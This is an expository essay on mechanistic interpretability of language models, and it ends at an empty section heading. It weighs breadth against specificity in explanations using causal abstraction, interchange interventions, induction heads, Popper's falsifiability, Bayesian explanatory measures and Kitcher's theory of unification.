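# The trade-off between breadth and specificity in mechanistic explanations of neural networks

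## What a mechanistic explanation of a network claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the causes inside it. Its explanations differ in breadth, which is the range of inputs, tasks or behaviours they apply to. They also differ in specificity, which is how narrowly they constrain what the network will do and how it will do it. Making an explanation broader often makes it less specific. If this goes far enough, the explanation rules out nothing the network could have done, so every test will confirm it.

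### Tokens, layers, heads and circuits

Most of the explanations at issue concern language models. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any sequence, it calculates how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives most of the probability to "Paris" and divides the rest among tens of thousands of other tokens. A separate program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this process to produce essays or computer code. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, so that it gives a higher probability to the tokens that come next in a huge body of text.

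Such models are usually transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the list at every position in the text. Part of what a layer adds comes from its attention heads. For the token at the current position, a head computes a weight for each earlier token, then brings over information from those earlier positions in proportion to the weights. The rest comes from a small network that processes each position separately, so in a standard transformer information moves between positions only through the heads. The numbers computed between input and output are called activations.

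A circuit is a group of these components that together do one job. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe circuits as sub-networks that closely reproduce the full model's performance on one narrow task.

### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Researchers can read every weight and activation of a network they have on their own machines, but they lack an account of why those numbers produce the network's behaviour. To describe what such an account should contain, the field has borrowed the concept of a mechanism from the philosophy of biology. In that literature, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) summarises it, a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised so as to produce a phenomenon. A mechanistic explanation of a network therefore names parts inside it and states what each part does. The explanation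 also implies a claim about what would happen if somebody changed one of those parts. Williams and colleagues warn against supposing that only one level of description is truly mechanistic. A biologist can study ion channels or whole organs, and an explanation of a network in terms of large components may be just as mechanistic as one in terms of single neurons.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require a valid explanation to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

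A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, which returns next-token probabilities, not the software around it. If a chatbot gets a date right because it called a search tool, that is a fact about the system, meaning the network and software together.

An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give an example of an explanation that is not ontic, in which a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. The explanation describes a chain of causes, but it is not ontic because the aether does not exist.

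The causal-mechanistic condition requires an explanation to give a chain of steps from cause to effect without gaps. This excludes many everyday explanations, such as those that give only a correlation (ice cream sells well on days with shark attacks), a purpose (the heart exists to pump blood) or a law (a metal rod expands in the heat because all metals do). A mechanistic explanation of the rod's expansion is that heat makes its atoms vibrate harder, which increases their average spacing and makes the rod longer.

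Falsifiability gets one line, in a companion paper: Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, require an explanation to yield testable predictions.

Saphra and Wiegreffe note that a definition requiring a complete pathway from the model's input to its output would exclude most of the early work in the field, and that few researchers have adopted it. It is better to treat a complete pathway as an ideal that explanations approach.

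An explanation can meet all four conditions and still not be worth having. One example is the complete trace of a network's arithmetic on a single input, with every multiplication written out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it exists for every network and amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output. The trace concerns the model, its entities are real, its causal chain has no gaps, and anyone can check it. It is also very specific, because it rules out every output but one. But it covers only one input and teaches a reader almost nothing, so specificity without breadth is not enough either.

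### Testing a claim about the inside

Suppose a network takes in three numbers and returns their sum. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use this case to show how a researcher can test a claim about intermediate steps, and a trimmed version of it is enough here. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. Written as a small causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each, it has two lines:

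S = x + y

output = S + z

A rival hypothesis is that the network adds y and z first. Both hypotheses predict the correct sum for every input, so a researcher can't tell them apart from the outputs alone and has to test the network's internal computation.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes, and lets everything downstream run normally. In the small model, one can fix S at 9 and observe the output. In the network, one overwrites some activations.

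To compare the two, the researcher needs an alignment map, a function that matches parts of the network's activity to variables in the simple model and translates that activity into values of those variables. Here the map might link S to the activations at some location L. The choice of L is a guess, and in practice researchers search many candidate locations.

The next step is a swap, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention. We run the small model on (1, 2, 3) but set S to 4 + 5 = 9, the value it would have on (4, 5, 6). The model outputs 9 + 3 = 12. We then run the network on (4, 5, 6), record the activations at L, and run it again on (1, 2, 3) with the recorded activations pasted in at L. If L holds the sum of the first two numbers, the network must output 12.

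Twelve would be weaker evidence than it looks, though. These two inputs differ by three in every place, so a location that held y + z would also give 12, as would one that held x + z. Taking the replacement from (2, 4, 9) instead pulls the hypotheses apart:

| What location L holds | Output with L taken from (4, 5, 6) | Output with L taken from (2, 4, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
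| x | 9 | 7 |
| x + y | 12 | 9 |
| y + z | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 13 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 15 |

The claim that L holds x + y is a small example of specificity. It predicts a 9 in the last column, and any other value there would refute it.

With digits from 0 to 9, there are a thousand possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of them. If the network and the small model agree after the swap for every pair, the small model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simple causal model that matches the network under corresponding interventions. The match depends on the alignment map, so a claim of causal abstraction is always about both the model and the map.

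Trained networks seldom match perfectly, and researchers therefore report a share. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, the fullest statement of the theory, define interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of swaps after which the two give the same output:

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps with matching outputs / swaps tried

If 940 swaps out of 1,000 match, the accuracy is 0.94. When both inputs in a swap are the same, pasting changes nothing, and the measure only checks whether the explanation and the network give the same output. Many researchers use the full measure to score faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches what the network computes. For example, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) apply it to a small language model they trained to add three numbers, in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural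 Networks*.

Swapping activations can show whether a location in the network contributes to the answer, which reading them cannot. A researcher can often train a second, simpler model (a probe) to recover x + y from some location, but Geiger and colleagues show that a probe can succeed at a location that plays no part in producing the answer. A swap there would leave the output at 6.

A causal abstraction deliberately omits detail, which can make an explanation better. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson is more detailed but explains less well, because it suggests that the bird would not have pecked at a scarlet target. Saying that it pecked because the target was red covers more cases, including the scarlet target, and still implies that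 the bird would not have pecked at a target of another colour. A broad explanation of a network can be better in the same way, as long as it still rules something out.

### Two sentences about one model

Consider two things people say about the same language model: "it predicts the next token" and "it uses attention to copy".

"It predicts the next token" covers everything the model does, whether it produces a sonnet, a correct proof, an incorrect proof, a refusal to answer or a page of gibberish, in any language and on any prompt. It rules out no output, because the model's designers built it to return only a probability for each possible next token. Putting 99 per cent on "banana" after the prompt about France would be as much a prediction of the next token as putting 99 per cent on "Paris". Changing the inside of the network doesn't test the explanation either. If someone silenced half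 the attention heads or scrambled the weights at random, the model would still produce a distribution over next tokens, though a useless one. The explanation describes the form of the output. By the four conditions it is model-level, but, like the remark that the heart exists to pump blood, it names no internal part and no step between input and output.

The explanation "It uses attention to copy" covers less, only the cases where the model repeats something from earlier in the text, such as a character's surname, a variable in a program or a quoted phrase. It refers to real parts of the model and suggests a process, but it doesn't specify when the model will copy or what. It is therefore compatible with the model repeating a surname or writing "she" instead, since the second result can be attributed to some other process. Switching off every attention head would stop copying from earlier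 positions, but this is true of any standard transformer, because nothing else carries information between positions. That prediction follows from the architecture and doesn't depend on any fact about this particular model.

A more detailed explanation can be tested. Suppose a researcher claims that a particular head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it (an induction head). This claim leads to two predictions, either of which could fail: on repeated text, silencing that head should lower the probability of the repeated token, and silencing an unrelated head in the same layer should not.

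### False, incomplete and vacuous

An explanation can fall short in three ways that call for different repairs.

An explanation is false if something it rules out happens. "The network adds y and z first" is false of a network that adds x and y first, and the swap from (2, 4, 9) exposes the error. Real cases are messier. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recount one in which two groups of researchers analysed the same algorithmic task and arrived at what looked like valid explanations of the same model. Wu and colleagues then observed that the proposed mechanisms contradicted each other, so they could not both be right as stated. The conflict could be found only because each group had described a specific mechanism. If both had reported only that the model "uses its weights to solve the task", their explanations would not have conflicted.

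An incomplete explanation is correct but omits steps. For example, a model given the text "ABABA" may use an induction head to predict "B". Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this account doesn't explain how the model recognises the text as a repeating pattern, or how it gets from attending to the earlier tokens to the answer "B". Researchers can add these steps without retracting the original explanation.

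A vacuous explanation may be true, but it is compatible with almost any behaviour, so no likely observation could count against it. "It predicts the next token" is true of every language model, so gathering more evidence for it accomplishes nothing. Pîslar and colleagues make the same point about causal models. A model with no internal structure "has no content" and is trivially faithful, while each piece of structure that a researcher adds is another claim that could be wrong.

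Incomplete and vacuous explanations differ by degree. A charitable reader could take "it uses attention to copy" as the induction-head explanation with nearly everything left out. An explanation is incomplete rather than vacuous if what remains could be false for some model of the same design. The claim about a named head meets this test, but the claim about attention in general hardly does, if at all, and defending it requires adding a commitment that it did not originally make.

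Requiring explanations to be falsifiable excludes those that predict nothing, but even a weak prediction, such as "copying stops when all attention stops", meets the requirement. A score that only counts failed predictions also favors vague explanations. An account of the three-number network that is right about nine swaps in ten loses a tenth of its score, while a statement that makes no claim about intermediate steps loses nothing.

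## How breadth and specificity can be measured, and why they pull apart

A score that only counts failed predictions does not reward an explanation for making predictions that could easily have failed. To do so, it must also measure how much the explanation rules out and over how many cases. Philosophers of science proposed ways to measure this long before neural networks existed.

### Covering more cases, claiming something more exact

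Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, a book that first appeared in German in 1934, compares four laws an astronomer might propose:

- p: all heavenly bodies with closed orbits move in circles
- q: all planets move in circles
- r: all heavenly bodies with closed orbits move in ellipses
- s: all planets move in ellipses

Because planets are heavenly bodies and circles are ellipses, p implies q, r and s, and q and r each imply s. Going from p to q, the law covers only planets instead of all heavenly bodies, which Popper calls a loss of universality. Going from p to r, the law still covers all heavenly bodies but allows any ellipse instead of only circles, which he calls a loss of precision. Universality corresponds to breadth, and precision to specificity.

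A law loses content when it covers fewer things or says something less precise about them. Popper defines a statement's empirical content as the class of its potential falsifiers, the possible observations that would contradict it. A comet on a long, thin ellipse contradicts the law that all heavenly bodies move in circles. It doesn't contradict the narrower law that all planets move in circles, or the less precise law that all heavenly bodies move in ellipses. A planet on the same path would contradict both laws about circles.

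The same pattern appears in claims about a language model:

| Texts covered | Exact claim | Looser claim |
|---|---|---|
| All texts in which the current token has occurred before | The model's top choice is the token that followed the last occurrence | The model's top choice is some token from the text |
| Only computer code in which the current token has occurred before | The model's top choice is the token that followed the last occurrence | The model's top choice is some token from the text |

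The exact claim about all texts implies the other three, just as p does, so an explanation can logically be both broader and more specific than its rivals. But such an explanation can be false in more ways. Any observation that refutes the loose claim about code also refutes the exact claim about all texts, and many observations refute only the exact claim. If a researcher widens a claim and the network behaves differently on the new texts, she has to loosen the claim to keep it true, and if she sharpens it, she may have to exclude some of the texts.

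Popper argues that the more falsifiable a statement is, the lower its logical probability, which is the probability it has by virtue of its form alone. A tautology permits everything, so its falsifiability is 0 and its logical probability is 1. A self-contradiction forbids everything, so these values are reversed. Popper recommends the theories that scientists can test most severely, and he says explicitly that these are the less probable ones.

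This ordering cannot rank every pair of statements, and most real disputes involve pairs it cannot rank. Law q is more precise than r, while r is more universal than q, and neither implies the other. Popper calls such statements non-comparable, and he doubts that anybody could put all statements on one numerical scale without adding something arbitrary from outside logic. In the table, the exact claim about code and the loose claim about all texts are non-comparable in this way. Comparing them requires a numerical measure, which depends on further assumptions.

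### The Bayesian measures

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, ask why people prefer some explanations to others. They treat an explanation as something that assigns a probability to every possible set of observations. By Bayes' rule, belief in an explanation after seeing the data is proportional to the prior belief multiplied by the probability the explanation assigned to the data. They split this calculation into parts and match each part to a quality that psychologists or philosophers had already named. Ayonrinde and Jaburi brought the resulting measures into interpretability.

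Write E for the explanation and x for the observations x₁ to xₙ, such as the tokens a model produced on n prompts. The first measure is

accuracy = P(x | E)

which is the probability that E gave to what in fact happened. Its logarithm is easier to work with, because the logarithms of independent observations add up.

precision = the expected value of log P(x | E), if E is true

Precision is the Bayesian measure closest to specificity. It measures how tightly E concentrates its probability on a few outcomes, and it equals the negative of E's entropy, the amount of uncertainty E leaves. A researcher can calculate it before running the network. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of a dropped object, "it falls because of gravity" is less precise than "it accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared", which excludes every other rate.

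Ayonrinde and Jaburi include the phrase "if E is true" in their text, but their formula averages over possible observations without stating that E supplies the probabilities. If the probabilities came from the network's actual behavior instead, the same formula would measure how well E fits the network, and a bold but mistaken explanation would count as imprecise. Wojtowicz and DeDeo's version separates boldness from fit, so it is the one to use here.

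The remaining measures separate single observations from the connections between them:

descriptiveness = log P(x₁ | E) + log P(x₂ | E) + … + log P(xₙ | E)

power = the expected descriptiveness, if E is true

co-explanation = log P(x | E) − descriptiveness

unification = the expected co-explanation, if E is true = precision − power

Descriptiveness is the total of how well an explanation, E, predicts each observation on its own, and power is the descriptiveness expected if E is true. Co-explanation is how much better E predicts the observations together than separately, and unification is the co-explanation expected if E is true.

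An explanation can have a lot of unification and hardly any power. Suppose a researcher claims that a model always produces the same token after a prompt as after a close paraphrase of it, without specifying the token. If the vocabulary has 50,000 equally likely tokens, this claim doesn't narrow down either output by itself, but it rules out all but 50,000 of the 2.5 billion possible pairs. Each output by itself has a probability of 1 in 50,000, or −15.6 bits as a base-2 logarithm, so power for the pair is −31.2 bits. Once the first output is known, so is the second, so the pair also has a probability of 1 in 50,000. Precision is therefore −15.6 bits, and unification, which is precision minus power, is +15.6 bits.

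Claims of this kind are unusually easy to test. Wojtowicz and DeDeo observe that the number of tests of a powerful theory grows linearly with the number of features examined, while the number of pairwise tests of a unifying theory grows with the square of that number. For example, 100 outputs allow 100 separate checks but 4,950 pairwise checks.

People don't always prefer the broader explanation. In an experiment that Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe, participants read two explanations of why a woman called Lois painted her nails in the shower. One was that she feared spilling polish on an antique bathroom rug, and the other was that she was obsessive-compulsive. Participants tended to prefer the first. This may be a bias, but it is partly reasonable, because the second explanation implies many other behaviours that the participants had not observed. The opposite mistake is overgeneralisation,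 where a reasoner applies one explanation to every case and allows no exceptions. Wojtowicz and DeDeo trace it to giving too much weight to unification or co-explanation and too little to descriptiveness.

What the observer chooses to record also affects how much of an explanation's precision counts as power and how much as unification. Wojtowicz and DeDeo imagine an illness in which a patient's temperature and blood oxygen vary together. If doctors recorded only temperature minus oxygenation, the explanation linking the two would lose co-explanation and gain the same amount of descriptiveness. The total would stay the same, which is a reason to measure specificity by the total.

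Unification in this sense is also a poor measure of breadth. For the network that adds three digits, a list of all thousand inputs and their outputs gives every output a probability of 1. Since the logarithm of 1 is 0, the list has the highest possible precision and power but a unification of zero. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the same of the complete trace of a network's arithmetic, which they criticize for treating each input independently. Yet the one-line rule "the output is x + y + z" also gives every output a probability of 1, so it gets the same scores as the list. The formula detects connections only when there is still some uncertainty that one observation can reduce. Preferring the rule to the list therefore requires a separate measure, such as description length, which is greater for the list because it has a thousand lines, or the philosopher Philip Kitcher's notion of stringency,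 which concerns how hard it is to fill in an explanatory pattern.

### Three claims and a vocabulary of 50,000

Precision and accuracy are enough to show how the trade-off works on a single set of outputs. The following example is invented and uses round numbers.

A model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Each prompt contains 100 different tokens, and on every prompt the model's output turns out to be one of them. The current token has always occurred earlier in the text. Three researchers propose explanations:

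- "Any token": the model will produce some token from its vocabulary.
- "Some context token": it will produce one of the 100 tokens in the prompt.
- "The follower": it will produce the token that followed the last occurrence of the current token.

Claims like these don't come with probabilities, so someone has to assign them. For the two looser claims, the natural choice is to divide the probability evenly among the tokens each allows. The researcher who proposes the follower claim is fairly confident, so she gives the predicted token a probability of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other 49,999.

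A claim's log loss on one output is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that appeared, so better predictions have lower loss. On every output, the loss is log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits, for "any token" and log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, for "some context token". The follower claim's loss is only 0.15 bits when it is right, but 18.9 bits when it is wrong, which is higher than the loss for "any token", a claim that rules nothing out.

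| Claim | Average cost if the follower claim is right on 80% of prompts | Right on 50% | Right on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any token | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Some context token | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| The follower | 3.9 | 9.5 | 17.1 |

All three claims cover every prompt, and the two looser ones are never wrong. The follower claim still beats "any token" when it is right on more than about 18 per cent of prompts, and it beats "some context token" as well when it is right on more than about 65 per cent.

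Probability ratios show why the two thresholds are so far apart. When the follower claim is right, it gives the output a probability of 0.9, which is 90 times the 0.01 that "some context token" gives it. When it is wrong, it gives the output about one five-thousandth of the probability that "some context token" does. Two successes slightly more than make up for one failure, since 90 × 90 is 8,100, so the follower claim has to be right on about two prompts in three to match "some context token". Against "any token", each success raises the ratio by a factor of 45,000 and each failure lowers it by a factor of only 10, so it takes more than four failures to cancel one success. A claim with almost any real information will therefore outscore an empty one, but it has to be right much more often to outscore a loose claim that is also true.

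At a success rate of 50 per cent, the abstract claim explains these outputs better. It is broad and still excludes 49,900 of the 50,000 tokens. The more exact claim is wrong too often to improve on it.

The precision of the three claims does not depend on these success rates. It is −15.6 bits for "any token", −6.6 for "some context token" and about −2.0 for the follower claim. If the follower claim were true as stated, its average loss would therefore be 2.0 bits per output. At a success rate of 50 per cent, the loss is 9.5 bits. Overconfidence accounts for only about 0.7 of the extra 7.5 bits, because giving the follower a probability of 0.5 would still produce a loss of 8.8. The rest arises because the claim is wrong half the time and then gives almost no guide to which of the other 49,999 tokens will appear.

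Precision alone doesn't indicate that an explanation is true, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi count it among the properties that do. The more precise claim p implies r, so p can't be more probable than r. But a precise explanation gains more support from an observation it predicts correctly, and loses more from one it gets wrong. Wojtowicz and DeDeo accordingly treat power as a virtue in some settings and a vice in others, and point out that the physicist Edwin Jaynes made it a general rule of inference to presume as little as possible beforehand. Precision is therefore useful to a researcher choosing what to test next, but it isn't a reason to believe an explanation that nobody has tested yet.

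One way to reduce the follower claim's loss is to state it with an accurate probability. If the claim is right on 10 per cent of prompts and the follower had been given a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9, the average loss would have been 14.5 bits, which is still better than "any token". A specific claim with accurate probabilities never does worse than an empty one. Accurate probabilities help much less against "some context token", because they only lower the share of prompts on which the follower claim must be right to beat it from 65 per cent to about 63.

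It is better to keep the broad claim as a fallback. Suppose the author again gives the follower a probability of 0.9 but spreads the remaining 0.1 over the other 99 tokens in the prompt. The penalty for a wrong answer falls from 18.9 bits to 10.0, and the threshold against "some context token" drops to about 34 per cent.

The author could also give up some breadth. Suppose half the prompts repeat an earlier passage word for word, and the follower claim is right on 95 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the others. Applied everywhere, it is right half the time and needs an average of 9.5 bits. If it applies only to prompts with a repeated passage, and "some context token" covers the rest, the average falls to 3.9. The narrower claim does better because it no longer covers the prompts where it usually fails. But the author has to state the restriction in terms of the prompts before seeing the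 outputs. Otherwise, any claim could be made perfect by restricting it to the cases where it happened to be right.

### Specificity under intervention

These costs concern only outputs, but the specificity of a mechanistic explanation should also show up in what it predicts about interventions. The philosopher James Woodward developed the interventionist theory of causation, in which X causes Y if changing X from outside would change Y in at least some circumstances. In *Causation in Biology*, Woodward (2009) distinguishes causal relationships by their stability, specificity and proportionality.

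Stability, the causal version of breadth, is whether a causal relationship continues to hold when background conditions change. If silencing an attention head stops a model from copying in English prose, Python code and strings of random letters, the relationship between that head and copying is more stable than if silencing it stopped copying only in Python.

Woodward connects causal specificity, a property of causes, with two ideas. One is what the philosopher David Lewis called influence, where many different changes to the cause produce many different changes in the effect. The other is the ideal of one cause with one effect. An attention head that copies tokens and also helps with grammar would fall short of that ideal, even if it controlled the copying finely.

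Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, propose a measure drawn from information theory. It is the mutual information between the values an experimenter sets and the effect that results:

causal specificity = H(effect) − H(effect | value set by the experimenter)

H is entropy, so the formula gives the number of bits by which knowing the intervention reduces uncertainty about the effect.

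Suppose a head copies one of the 100 tokens in a prompt, and a researcher has found the activations that determine which one. She overwrites them to select each token equally often, and the model produces the selected token every time. Learning which token she selected removes all 6.6 bits of an observer's uncertainty about the output, so the causal specificity is 6.6 bits. A second researcher, working on the same prompt, can only switch the head on and off. The model always produces the same name when the head is on and "she" when it is off. If he switches it off in half his runs, the causal specificity is 1 bit. Both researchers have found a cause, but the first researcher's cause gives much finer control. In this kind of experiment, an explanation that names only something to switch off, such as "attention", can never predict more than one bit's worth of difference.

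The measure depends on how often the experimenter chooses each value. If the second researcher turned the head off in only one run out of a hundred, he would get 0.08 bits from the same head. The first researcher would get 0.15 bits instead of 6.6 if she selected one token 99 per cent of the time and divided the remaining 1 per cent among the others. More generally, Griffiths and colleagues point out that nobody can say how specific a cause is without first stating how probable each of its values is. They illustrate the measure by comparing coding DNA with other factors in a simple model of how cells make messenger RNA. Interpretability researchers also choose the prompts and replacement values when they measure how strongly a component controls an output, so two teams could publish very different figures for the same head and both be correct.

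More causal specificity isn't always better, either. No cause controls a model's output more finely than the complete prompt, but citing the prompt doesn't explain what happens inside the model. Proportionality, the third feature on Woodward's list, addresses causes that include too much detail, as the prompt does.

### Abstract causes that fit their effects

In Woodward's account, a cause is proportional to its effect when changes in the cause correspond to changes in the effect and the description of the cause contains no irrelevant detail. In Yablo's example of a bird that pecks at anything red, "crimson" is too narrow a description of the cause and "coloured" would be too broad.

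The network that adds three digits shows how the idea can be measured. Hold z fixed and let x and y take every pair of values equally often. There are three candidates for what a location in the network contributes to the output:

| What the location holds | Bits needed to state its value | Bits it gives about the output |
|---|---|---|
| The pair (x, y) | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| The sum x + y | 4.0 | 4.0 |
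| Whether x + y is odd or even | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The pair determines the output completely, but 2.6 of its bits are irrelevant to the output, since 2 and 7 lead to the same answer as 4 and 5. Whether the sum is odd or even contains nothing irrelevant, but it leaves 3 bits of the output undetermined. The sum has neither fault. It is more abstract than the pair, because many pairs share one sum, yet it predicts the output just as well. An explanation in terms of the sum could also be false, as the swaps showed for a network that adds y and z first, so an explanation can leave out a great deal and still be far from vacuous.

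Philosophers disagree about whether this gives abstract explanations any real advantage. Ross, in *Multiple Realizability, a Causal Perspective*, recounts Elliott Sober's argument that there is no convincing reason to consider higher-level causes more explanatory, and that how much detail scientists give is a matter of taste. The three rows of the table suggest that taste matters less than this once a researcher has chosen which effect to explain. But that choice affects how much detail the explanation needs. If another part of the network used x without y, a researcher who wanted to explain that part as well would need the pair.

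Franklin-Hall (2014) raises a more damaging objection in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*. She argues that proportionality either can't favour abstract causes at all or favours causes so abstract that they are almost vacuous. In one of her examples, a car crashed on a bend. A detailed explanation uses a variable with two values, 50 miles per hour, at which the car crashed, and 20, at which it would not have. A more abstract explanation uses the values "over 30" and "not over 30". Intuitively, the abstract explanation is better. But in both explanations, one value corresponds to crashing and the other to not crashing, so the definition of proportionality, taken literally, gives no reason to choose between them.

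The obvious repair is to require the values of the cause to cover every possibility, which 50 and 20 don't. Franklin-Hall replies that this goes too far. Consider a variable with the values "something sufficient for a crash was present" and "nothing sufficient for a crash was present". It covers every possibility, matches the effect perfectly, and contains no irrelevant detail, but it doesn't explain why the car crashed. She finds that balancing this requirement against stability doesn't solve the problem either, and concludes that interventionists need stricter rules about what may count as a variable. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher level causation and explanation* (2023) notes that many philosophers regard proportionality as problematic or ill-defined, and that several have turned to information theory for an exact definition. But information theory alone won't exclude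 a variable like Franklin-Hall's, because in a table like the one above it would carry exactly the same information as the effect.

The equivalent for the adding network is "it was in a state that leads to 12". A fairly natural rule excludes this by requiring that a researcher be able to determine the value of the cause without using the effect. A speedometer, for example, shows whether a car is doing more than 30 before it reaches the bend. Similarly, a researcher who claims that location L holds x + y can write down in advance which activations stand for 9, then check what the network does with them. She can't write down which activations count as "a state that leads to 12" until the network has produced its answer.

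## Unification and the demand for stringent patterns

The rule "the output is x + y + z" gets the same Bayesian score for unification as a list of a thousand sums, although the rule explains more. In his 1974 essay "Explanation and Scientific Understanding", the philosopher Michael Friedman argued that people come to understand the world by reducing the number of brute facts, the facts they have to accept without an explanation. This is a reason to prefer the rule, which replaces the list's thousand brute facts about the network with one.

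Friedman's version of the idea ran into technical difficulties. In *Explanatory Unification* (1981), and more fully in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), Kitcher proposed counting patterns of reasoning instead of facts. In his view, scientists explain the world by using the same few patterns to derive descriptions of many different phenomena. A derivation therefore explains its conclusion only if it belongs to the set of derivations that best unifies everything scientists currently accept.

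### Filling in a pattern

Kitcher forms a schematic sentence by replacing some of the words in an ordinary sentence with letters. For example, "Organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anaemia" becomes "Organisms homozygous for A develop P" (homozygous organisms have two copies of the same gene variant). A sequence of schematic sentences is a schematic argument. An argument pattern consists of a schematic argument, filling instructions and a classification. The filling instructions specify what may replace each letter, which here is the name of a gene variant for A and the name of a trait for P. The classification specifies which lines are premises and how the other lines follow from them.

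One of his examples is Homology, a pattern that Darwin introduced to explain why two groups of organisms share a trait. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. G and G* descend from a common ancestral species S.
2. Almost all members of S had trait P.
3. P is heritable and stayed stable in both lineages.
4. Therefore, almost all members of G and G* have P.

A biologist can fill this in for humans and chimpanzees, with "having no tail" as P, but not for the wings of birds and bats, because their last common ancestor had no wings, which makes the second premise false. Kitcher admits only derivations whose premises scientists accept, so Homology explains a great many shared traits, but traits that evolved twice need a different pattern.

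Kitcher calls one pattern more stringent than another if its conditions are harder to satisfy, and he gives two rules for comparing them. If two patterns have the same form, the more stringent one allows fewer replacements for its placeholder letters, or has a fixed word where the other has a letter. A pattern can also be more stringent because it spells out intermediate steps that the other leaves open. A pattern is useless if it has no restrictions, because every argument fits it, or if it has as many as possible, because only one argument fits it. "It predicts the next token" is close to the loose extreme, and the complete trace of a network's arithmetic on one input is close to the strict one.

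The last piece of Kitcher's apparatus is the generating set, a set of patterns that together produce all the derivations in a collection. The set must be complete, meaning that anyone who adopts a pattern must accept every derivation that fits it and has accepted premises. For example, Kitcher suggests that someone's views about explanation are incoherent if they use a pattern to explain the path of Mars but refuse to count the matching derivation for Venus as an explanation.

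Kitcher then ranks generating sets by their unifying power, which rises with the number of different conclusions they produce and the stringency of their patterns, and falls with the number of patterns. He doesn't say how much weight each factor should have. His exact rule ranks one set above another only if the first is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. He hopes that when two sets have different strengths, someone can always find a third that combines them, but he admits he doesn't know whether this is true.

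Kitcher's history of genetics shows that scientists sometimes give up stringency to cover more cases. An early pattern contained the premise that organisms pass on different genes independently of one another. This is false of many genes on the same chromosome, so geneticists replaced the premise with a blank for the probability that two given genes are inherited together. By Kitcher's first rule, this made the pattern less stringent. However, the pattern uses one probability for each pair of genes, so a geneticist who has estimated it from one cross has to use the same figure for the next, where it could turn out to be wrong. Scientists can therefore put a blank in a pattern without making it fit every result, provided that something other than the result they want to explain determines what goes in the blank.

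### Two patterns for a language model

The demand for stringency is there to exclude patterns like this one:

α, therefore α

Under the filling instructions, α can be any statement that scientists accept. This single pattern yields every accepted statement as a conclusion, so no alternative can use fewer patterns or yield more accepted conclusions. Its explanation of why salt dissolves would be that salt dissolves. Philosophers call this spurious unification, and in Kitcher's theory only the pattern's lack of stringency counts against it.

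Explanations of language models can be written in the same format. Suppose that the program that picks tokens always takes the one to which the model gave the highest probability. The pattern behind "it output t because t was the likely next token" is then:

1. After prompt c, t was the likely next token.
2. The model outputs the likely next token.
3. Therefore, the model output t after c.

The filling instructions allow any prompt for c and any token for t. Call this pattern Prediction. The pattern for an induction head, which can be called Induction, is longer:

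1. The last token of prompt c also occurs earlier in c, where t follows it.
2. From a repeated token, head h attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence.
3. Head h raises the probability of any token it attends to.
4. After c, the rest of the model did not favour another token strongly enough to overtake t.
5. Therefore, the model output t after c.

Here the filling instructions require h to be the name of one particular head, the same one for every prompt.

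One example is the prompt "Anna Petrov met Tom Reyes. That evening, Anna", where, for simplicity, each word and punctuation mark counts as one token in a vocabulary of 50,000.

| | Prediction | Induction |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts it applies to | All | Those whose last token occurs earlier |
| Tokens that could replace t after this prompt | 50,000 | 1 ("Petrov") |
| If the model outputs "laughed" | The pattern still fits | The pattern can't be filled in |
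| What a researcher has to find inside the network | Nothing | A head that behaves as described |

If "likely" means likely according to the model, the first premise of Prediction is true of whatever token the model outputs, and the pattern is hardly better than "α, therefore α". In Induction, only the fourth premise looks like a loophole, and it can be tested. A researcher who sees "laughed" can always say that the rest of the model outweighed head h, but if she silences the head and the probability of "Petrov" stays the same, the head wasn't raising that probability.

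Kitcher's exact rule doesn't rank Prediction and Induction, though most readers will think Induction is the better explanation where it applies. Prediction yields more conclusions and Induction is more stringent, so neither is at least as good as the other in every respect. Ranking them depends on how one combines the criteria. If unifying power were something like a product of the criteria, a pattern with no stringency would have no unifying power, however much it covered. If it were a sum, a pattern could cover enough to make up for having no stringency. Kitcher clearly intends such patterns to rank lower, but his theory contains no formula that guarantees this.

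### Moving the content into the filling instructions

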